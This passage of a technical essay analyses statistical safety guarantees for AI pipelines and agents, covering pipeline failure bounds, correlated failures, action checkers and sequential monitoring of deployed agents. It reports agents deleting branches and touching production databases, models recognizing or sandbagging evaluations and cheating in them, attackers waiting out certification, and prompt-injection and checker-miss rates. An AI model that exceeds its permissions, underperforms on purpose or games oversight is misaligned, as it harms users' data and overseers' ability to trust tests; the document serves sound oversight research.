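Testing all the steps together removes the need to know how their failures are related. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) does this for a program that finds names in news text, links each name to a database entry and assigns it a type. At each stage, conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers. When each stage had a separate 90% guarantee, all three sets contained the right answer in 86.5% of cases, compared with the 72.9% expected if failures were independent.

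Kotte instead took each example's largest error score over the three stages and set a single threshold for it, as Calafiore did for the steps of a prediction. All three sets then contained the right answer in 96.4% of cases, compared with 93.4% when the 10% tolerance was split equally among the stages, and the sets were no larger on average. All the misses came from the hardest fifth of cases, where all three sets contained the right answer 82% of the time. With a tolerance of 20%, the method reached 76.6% over all cases, below the 80% that its theorem guarantees on average over calibration sets.

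This method requires every stage's scores on the same examples, which a team may not have if the stages come from different vendors. Li therefore compared several ways to bound the risk of a finished pipeline. Li tested six open language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on two datasets. Each model first sorted network traffic into five categories and then chose among four variants of an attack. A stage failed if its set of labels left out the true one.

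Each stage had a tolerance of 5%, and the pipelines failed on 7.3% of cases on average. For two stages, the total is exactly

P( either fails ) = P( first fails ) + P( second fails ) − P( both fail )

so an auditor can subtract a lower bound on the overlap from the sum. The table shows the bounds, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | Bound on the pipeline's failure rate |
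|---|---|
| Sum of the two tolerances | 10.0% |
| Sum of separately audited stage bounds | 10.6% |
| Separately audited stage bounds minus the audited overlap | 9.9% |
| Audit of the whole pipeline, 1,376 or 3,500 cases | 8.6% |
| Audit of the whole pipeline, 109 or 397 cases | 12.4% |

The larger audit of the whole pipeline gave a bound 13.7% tighter than the sum of the tolerances, while the audit of separate parts gave one only 0.6% tighter. The smaller audit gave a looser bound than no audit. Even with the larger whole-pipeline audit, only seven of the 12 pipelines had a bound below 10%. The two guarantees aren't quite the same, however, because the 10% holds on average over calibration sets, whereas the whole-pipeline audit bounds, with 95% confidence, the failure rate of the pipelines that Li actually calibrated.

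Overlap between the stages' failures is hard to certify when it is rare. If both stages fail together in 0.1% of cases, an auditor needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Overlap is also easy to create by accident. In an earlier version of the experiment, the second stage's label only renamed the first stage's, so the two stages failed together almost by construction. The estimated improvement over the sum was 37% in that version and fell to 14% once the second stage had its own task.

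### Why pairs are not enough

With three or more stages, an auditor who knows how often each stage fails and how often each pair fails together still can't calculate the total risk. Li gives an example with two pipelines of three stages each:

| Number of stages that fail | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 4% |
| 1 | 0% | 69% |
| 2 | 69% | 0% |
| 3 | 4% | 27% |

In both pipelines, each stage fails on 50% of runs and both stages in every pair fail together on 27%, so all pairwise correlations are the same. Yet pipeline A fails on 73% of runs and pipeline B on 96%.

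Subtracting the overlaps of all three pairs from the sum would give 150% − 81% = 69%, which is too low for both pipelines. A run in which all three stages fail is counted three times in the sum and then subtracted three times, once for each pair, so it isn't counted at all.

A valid bound subtracts fewer overlaps. Stage 2 adds only the runs where it fails and stage 1 doesn't, and stage 3 adds at most the runs where it fails and stage 2 doesn't. The total is therefore at most 150% − 27% − 27% = 96%, which equals pipeline B's risk. For longer pipelines, the auditor can link the stages in a tree and subtract the overlap between each linked pair.

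### A change of dataset

Li also ran first-stage classifiers on traffic from the dataset they had not been trained or calibrated on. In all 12 tests of 2,000 cases each, every prediction set left out the true label, although the classifiers' top choice was right in up to 78% of cases.

The cause was a threshold that was too high for the new traffic. In one test, a label needed a probability of 98.8% to enter the set. That was reasonable for familiar traffic, but on the new traffic the model never gave the true label more than 86.6%. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty. Empty sets should be rare under familiar conditions, and an operator can notice them without knowing the true labels, so this shift would be easy to detect, but a shift that made a model confidently wrong would not produce them.

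### When only one stage can be wrong

A model cascade sends each question to a cheap model first, and to a more expensive one only if the cheap model's confidence is too low. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, use the fact that a cascade accepts at most one answer per question. Two stages therefore can't both contribute an error to the same question, so the cascade's total risk is exactly the sum of the stages' contributions, even if the models make similar mistakes.

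Each stage's contribution to the total error rate must be a share of all questions. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 answers and two of those 10 are wrong, its own error rate is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the total.

The designer divides the total tolerance among the stages, fixes the confidence thresholds, and runs the cascade on n fresh questions for each stage. A stage that accepts m wrong answers passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is within its share of the tolerance. The cascade is used only if every stage passes, and otherwise a fallback replaces it. The guarantee holds on average over the data used for certification, and every fallback answer counts as harmless, even if it is wrong.

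Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of three models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three question-answering benchmarks. In their main comparison, which used a very loose tolerance of 45%, the cascade accepted wrong answers to 17% to 35% of questions. That rate was 1.3 to 2 percentage points lower than with a method that checks only the total, or four to six questions out of 300. The middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the cascade on all three benchmarks.

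Fixing each stage's share in advance can also make a cascade fail certification even when the stages' combined error is within the tolerance. On a set of math problems with a tolerance of 25%, the stages' corrected error figures added up to 18.2%, but the cascade failed because the third stage had 3.12% against a share of 3.07%.

### Trying again

A failed attempt may leave an agent closer to its goal. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies this for dangerous tasks, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, where completion is the bad event. Suppose the agent must pass k milestones in order, each attempt at a milestone succeeds with probability p, and the agent can make B attempts in total.

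If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass all k milestones in a row. This streak can end at any of B − k + 1 attempts, and each possible streak has probability p^k. By Boole's inequality,

P( completion ) ≤ (B − k + 1) p^k ≈ B p^k

An agent that keeps its progress needs only k successes, anywhere among its B attempts. There are C(B, k) ways to choose those attempts, so

P( completion ) ≤ C(B, k) p^k ≈ (Bp)^k / k!

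The approximation for the agent that starts over is accurate when p and B p^k are small, and the one for the agent that keeps its progress is accurate when Bp is small. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk from the agent that starts over, but with four milestones it multiplies the risk from the agent that keeps its progress by about 16. If p is also 1% and there are 100 attempts, the agent that starts over completes the task in about one in a million campaigns, while the agent that keeps its progress completes it in 1.8% of them. A coding agent that saves its files is closer to the agent that keeps its progress.

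### What forty failures can certify

Evaluators often test each milestone separately by starting the agent from a prepared state. Suppose it fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The probability of this record is

( (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄) )^10

At 97.5% confidence, the evaluator can rule out every combination of success rates that makes this probability less than 2.5%. If the four rates are equal, the largest rate the evaluator can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^40 = 0.025, so p = 8.8%.

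For the agent that starts over, p⁴ is then about 0.006%, the largest product among the remaining combinations, so the bound (B − 3)p⁴ stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raised this limit to 185 with a computer search that bounds the completion probability more precisely for all remaining combinations. For the agent that keeps its progress, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same record justifies only ten attempts.

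The table shows how the number of certified attempts depends on the record:

| Milestones | Failed tests at each | Completion limit | Attempts if the agent starts over | Attempts if it keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1% | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 1% | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 1% | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 1% | 222,455 | 31 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 6 |

If the number of tests doubles, an agent with saved progress may make about twice as many attempts, while an agent that starts over may make about 15 times as many. Checkpoints that save only some of the progress give results in between.

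The record of forty failures comes from a 2024 evaluation of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra by Phuong and colleagues. They reported that a single complete try had less than a one in 2,700 chance of succeeding, and made no claim about repeated tries. Those models are long out of date, so the calculation illustrates the method, not the abilities of current agents.

### From the audit to deployment

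These figures are valid only if success rates in deployment never exceed those measured in the audit, whatever has happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the audit doesn't test it. It could fail if the prepared starting states are harder to work from than those the agent reaches by itself, or if the agent learns from its failed attempts.

A cap on the average success rate isn't enough, because it is a marginal guarantee and multiplying rates across attempts requires a conditional one. Suppose a task has two milestones, and on 1% of days someone has left a password exposed, which makes every attempt succeed. On other days every attempt fails. Testing each milestone on a separate random day would give each a success rate of 1%. An agent that attempts both on the same day has a 1% chance of completing the task, rather than the 0.01% found by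 multiplying the rates, because if it passes the first milestone it is certain to pass the second.

The model also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route to the goal. Højmark and colleagues (2024), cited by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, found that estimates based on milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task. Complete runs can reveal a large gap between the estimated and actual rates, but a gap between two very small probabilities would take very many runs to detect.

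### A million tasks

If each task has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, a million tasks will produce 100 failures on average. This holds even if the failures are correlated, because the expected number of failures is always the sum of the individual tasks' chances of failing.

The risk may also be spread unevenly across queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that much of it often comes from the few worst queries, which a small test can easily miss. Even when a model's response to a test query is harmless, they can calculate how likely a particular harmful output was. They extrapolate from the ten highest of these probabilities to estimate the probability for the worst query in a much larger set.

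For two models from 2024 and their base versions, tests of at most 1,000 queries were used to forecast the highest probability of failure among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A developer can use them to anticipate failures that the test didn't produce, but they aren't guarantees, because they're extrapolated from the ten worst cases and the rarest cases may not follow the same trend.

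Failures that average 100 per million tasks can be spread out or clustered. If they are independent, the count in a batch of a million tasks has a standard deviation of 10 and will almost always lie between 70 and 130. Suppose instead that all copies share a flaw that makes every task fail on one day in 10,000. With a million tasks a day, the average is still 100 failures a day, but 9,999 days out of 10,000 have none and the remaining day has a million. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the failures of any two tasks raises the standard deviation from 10 to 1,000.

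*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same base model can all fail on the same inputs, which defeats the purpose of using several for reliability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines how insurers could cover AI agents, lists other shared causes of failure, including jailbreaks that work on every model, malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, and weaknesses in a protocol that nearly all agents use.

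Using different models reduces this risk, but by less than if the models failed independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents from several companies write versions of a program in three languages. The program decides from radar data whether to authorize a missile launch. The researchers ran a million inputs through the 48 versions that passed an initial test. On 429 of these inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

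A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the average would have been below one if the programs had failed independently.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that models from different providers give identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies erred together more than two weak models from the same company. It is unknown whether this holds outside finance. In Li's pipeline, some cases were hard for every model. On the dataset where the stages' failures overlapped most, their correlation was 0.51 whether one model handled both stages or two different models did.

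Such overlap lowers the risk of a pipeline that needs every stage to succeed, but raises the risk of a system that relies on backups. If two stages each fail 5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 9.8% when their failures are independent and 8.3% when the correlation is 0.3. The chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.7%.

An operator who knows only the average risk per task knows little about how many failures could happen on the worst day. If 100 failures are expected in a day, the chance of 1,000 or more could be as high as 10% by Markov's inequality, but it would be practically zero if failures were independent. Testing one copy at a time can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

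## What an overseer of AI agents can and cannot take from these methods

An overseer who hears that an agent has a failure rate of 0.1% doesn't yet know whether that means 0.1% of calls, tasks or days, or what counts as a failure. The developer has to declare six things before the figure means anything. The table fills them in for a coding agent that can write to a company's repositories and databases:

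| Declaration | Example |
|---|---|
| Bad event | The agent destroys data that the user didn't ask it to destroy and that no backup can restore |
| Horizon | One task of at most 200 tool calls |
| Tolerance | 0.1% of tasks |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Population of tasks | Maintenance tasks like last quarter's, with the same model, prompt and harness |
| Fallback | Block the call and ask an engineer; without an answer, the call stays blocked |

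The example is invented, but such accidents happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an automatic checker for a coding agent's actions. The article mentions earlier incidents in which agents deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and tried to change the structure of a production database.

This agent would pass the zero-failure rule if it completed 2,995 test tasks without a failure. At 1,000 tasks a day, a tolerance of 0.1% per task still allows one irreversible loss a day on average. If the 0.1% applied to each call instead of each task, up to 18% of tasks could fail, even if failures were independent.

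The population has to include the conditions under which the agent works. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) call the certified conditions the operational design domain. The guarantee lapses outside this domain, and the system must then restrict its plan or hand over to a human. Bensalem and colleagues also limit which tools the agent may use and how long it may run before a checkpoint.

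### How many reviews a fallback creates

Asking a human is a fallback action, but people can review only a limited number of calls. On 10,000 real tool calls, Anthropic's checker blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The example company makes up to 200,000 calls a day, so the same rate would produce up to 800 false alarms a day. Reviewing 800 alarms at three minutes each would take 40 hours, or a day's work for five full-time reviewers. The checker's fast first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, which would mean up to 17,000 false alarms and 850 hours of review a day.

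The slower second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous calls through. The full checker missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage. If 20 of the day's calls are dangerous, each in a different task, the checker flags about 17, and reviewers see one real danger in every 49 alarms. The other three or so go through, which is about 0.34% of tasks and more than three times the tolerance. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

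Reviewers may not stop the flagged calls either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. The gap between testers and checker is large, although the testers weren't working on their own projects and Anthropic sells the product. If reviewers did no better on the 17 flagged calls, they would stop only about two, but they may be more careful when they know that a checker has raised an alarm.

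When Anthropic's system blocks an action, the agent first looks for another way to do its task. Few blocks reach a human, who takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a block in roughly 10% of sessions. If each of those sessions needed one review, 1,000 sessions would create about 100 reviews.

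*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models reviewer fatigue. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it reaches 20%. With C = 25 and a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when 64% of actions were escalated. This pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in people, but Anthropic's experiment suggests the same pattern.

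An overseer can also limit the number of escalations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a large number of escalations should narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. To stay within a cap of 100 reviews a day, the example company would have to keep its false-alarm rate at or below 0.05% or run fewer tasks.

### Watching a certificate in use

The 2,995-task test has a fixed length. If a team instead watches a dashboard and deploys when the results look good, the agent gets many chances to pass by luck. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives this as a reason to use sequential tests. These tests also let the overseer check a deployed agent after every task.

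The usual tool is an e-process, a running score that starts at 1. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) defines it so that, if the hypothesis being tested is true, the score's average is at most 1 no matter when someone chooses to stop. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α.

For the coding agent, the hypothesis is that each task has at most a 0.1% chance of failure, whatever happened before. The overseer compares this with a failure rate of 1%:

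- After a failure, multiply the score by 0.01/0.001 = 10.
- After a clean task, multiply it by 0.99/0.999 = 0.991.

If the true rate is 0.1%, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The overseer withdraws write access when the score reaches 20. An agent that meets the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of ever losing access.

Suppose the agent completes 50 clean tasks, which lower the score to 0.64, and then fails once. The score rises to 6.4. Another 30 clean tasks lower it to 4.8, and a second failure raises it to 48, so the agent loses write access and needs a new certificate. An agent with a 1% failure rate from the start would lose write access after an average of about 275 tasks and between two and three failures.

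The rule has two weaknesses. First, the score tends to fall at a constant failure rate of 0.2%, which is twice the tolerance. A formula in Singh (2026), *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, shows that the score tends to fall at any constant rate below 0.39%. Second, a long record without failures delays the alarm. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the score is about 0.0001, and six failures in quick succession would be needed to raise it to 20. The overseer can reduce both problems by averaging several scores that use different alternative rates and starting dates.

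In the tests reported in *Who Drifted* (2026), a common non-sequential method raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing had changed, while an e-process stayed within its stated false-alarm rate. *Who Drifted* also checks separately whether the judge that scores the outcomes has changed, because a more lenient judge makes an agent look safer.

Sequential tests can still fail when real data break their assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) studied forecasting systems where this happened. One kind of detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs, and the automatic response to alarms caused the damage in the study. Halting a coding agent in the middle of a task can also do damage, so developers need to test the procedure for withdrawing an agent as carefully as the agent itself.

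### Harms that no rule can check

A chance constraint needs a function that turns positive when the bad event happens. Software can check whether a deleted file has a backup, but it can't reliably check whether the user wanted the file deleted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

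Human labels don't settle such cases if the reviewers disagree. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and another called only 45 safe.

When a harm is not clearly defined, an overseer can instead impose a stricter rule that software can check, which is a form of constraint tightening. For example, the overseer might forbid the agent from ever overwriting shared history, even when the user wants it to. Such rules make the agent less useful and cover only harms that someone has thought of.

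*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability of failures of a kind that testing hasn't yet revealed. A classical estimate shows how this is possible. If five kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 5/1,000, or 0.5%. But the count includes only failures that someone recognizes when they occur, so it omits a data leak that nobody notices.

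### Agents that recognize a test

A test result applies to later use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. Singh cites mixed evidence on whether it does. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that language models often know when they are being evaluated, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that this has limited effect on their behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models can deliberately underperform when prompted to. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) examines how audits and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve. AISI has also caught models cheating in evaluations and treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

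Singh proves that no pre-deployment test can solve this problem alone. Imagine an attacker who can interfere with an agent but does nothing until the agent has its certificate. Until then, the evaluator sees exactly what a safe system would produce. Suppose the evaluator certifies safe systems with probability at least 1 − γ, and the certificate allows H unsupervised tasks. If the attacker can raise the failure probability from p to v, the expected number of extra failures is at least

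H (v − p)(1 − γ)

A failure rate that rises from 0% to 50% over 1,000 tasks, with γ = 5%, gives 475 failures. A longer test doesn't reduce this number as long as safe systems still pass it.

The attacker doesn't have to know when the test ends. In one experiment, a language model told to cause violations controlled attacks on a simulated banking agent and received only unreliable hints about whether testing was over. On average, it put the probability that testing had ended at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. This shows what an outside attacker could do, but it isn't evidence that models behave this way on their own.

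Continued monitoring with permanent withdrawal is a partial remedy. In 48 simulated deployments of 24 tasks each, Singh's monitor cut the average number of violations from 12 to 3.8, even though the attacker could see its score. It stopped 45 of the 48 deployments and raised no false alarms in 48 runs without attacks. Part of the reduction came from the agent attempting fewer tasks, 12.2 on average, but the violation rate per attempted task also fell, from 50% to 31%.

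Singh also proves a limit on the number of violations above a reference rate, whatever the attacker does. At a reference rate of 0.1%, which permits ten failures in 10,000 tasks, that limit is more than 1,100 extra failures. The monitor would normally stop the agent much sooner, but the theorem alone gives little protection at small tolerances.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

An attacker, unlike the weather in Charnes and Cooper's scheduling problem, chooses the inputs that will do the most harm, so the assumption that future inputs are random draws from the tested population fails. If an agent's 0.1% failure rate comes from one input in 1,000 on which it always fails, an attacker who finds that input can make the agent fail every time.

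The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) says that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, but that the time needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours.

More recent results are better but cover only specific attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios in which outside content contained hidden instructions, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the checker on, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable safeguard. Repeated attempts at one scenario aren't independent, so it is safest to count each scenario as one trial. Zero successes in 72 trials puts the success rate in similar scenarios below about 4%, at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to an attacker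 who studies the new system and designs attacks for it.

The overseer needs a limit that holds for every input, as in robust MPC. The filter that Baheri and Wei build from logs provides such a limit if its assumptions hold. A simpler measure is to withhold permissions. An agent can't delete backups with credentials that don't allow it, whatever text it reads.

### The dispute over quantitative guarantees

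*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should provide quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. It proposes three components: a world model that predicts how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model and specification correspond to the dynamics model and constraint in MPC. The proof may establish only an upper bound on the probability of harm.

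They argue that testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Powerful AI is also likely to change the conditions assumed in its tests. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

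In a related argument, Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check is enough for an agent, because the necessary information arrives at different times. A care robot can check an instruction against house rules before looking around, but it can check whether a room is open only after sensing the room, and how hard it is pushing only while moving. They then multiply the conditional success rates of these three layers of checks.

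Another of their formulas can overstate safety because it subtracts the overlap of every pair of failures from the total risk, which removes too much risk for Li's three-stage pipelines. Bensalem and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to estimate these probabilities for language-model agents, whose steps depend on one another.

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that we are far from having a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry and biology, and that a proof would also need very detailed data about the current state of the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality, and would rather study specific threats directly.

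Nora Ammann argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the model can leave much unknown as long as its bounds are correct. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Robust MPC uses error bounds in the same way. Ammann also proposed monitoring the system and switching to a cautious backup if the observations contradict the model. Hatfield-Dodds answered that correct bounds would be too loose to be useful outside closed, well-understood domains, and asked for a demonstration.

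An exchange about DNA synthesis machines shows how much a safety proof depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds argued that biologists know far too little to prove a DNA sequence harmless to humans. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied that the machine would only have to prove that a sequence is on an approved list. That proof is much easier, but the biosafety board that writes the list still has to judge, without proof, which sequences are safe.

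Ammann concedes that natural language is too open for a formal definition of a safe chatbot, and sees better prospects in power grids, supply chains and software. A coding agent falls between these cases because engineers can define precisely which files it may change, but not every harmful change to a file it is allowed to edit.

The main funded attempt at such guarantees, a £59 million programme backed by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally aimed to demonstrate them in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency cancelled the second funding call for those applications and turned to cybersecurity because AI was advancing faster than expected. Existing projects continue. The change delays the kind of demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for, but it doesn't show that the critics are right. Software is an easier place to start because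 the code supplies much of the model.

### Who may set the tolerance

A company can decide how much risk to accept for its own files. If the files belong to customers, the company benefits from the time the agent saves, but the customers bear much of any loss. A per-task risk tolerance also doesn't show each customer's total risk. If 1,000 tasks a year touch one customer's data and each has an independent 0.1% risk of loss, the customer has a 63% chance of at least one loss that year.

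If the customers would accept a 1% risk per year, the tolerance per task must be 0.001%, by Boole's inequality. Certifying that tolerance takes about 300,000 clean tasks instead of 3,000. A company that sets the tolerance by itself has a reason to choose one it can afford to test.

Max Tegmark argues in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as drugs without such bounds are. Under such a law, someone would still have to choose the bounds. Dalrymple and colleagues say that they should ideally be chosen through collective deliberation, and suggest limits on how many harmful events of each size may occur per year. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann treats how to choose them as an unsolved problem, and wants research on how affected groups can deliberate about acceptable risks and how to combine their preferences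 when they disagree.

Until such procedures exist, a regulator could require developers to publish the six declarations and to state the risk per affected person as well as per task. Customers could then see that a 0.1% tolerance per task means a 63% chance of losing data within a year, and could refuse that risk.
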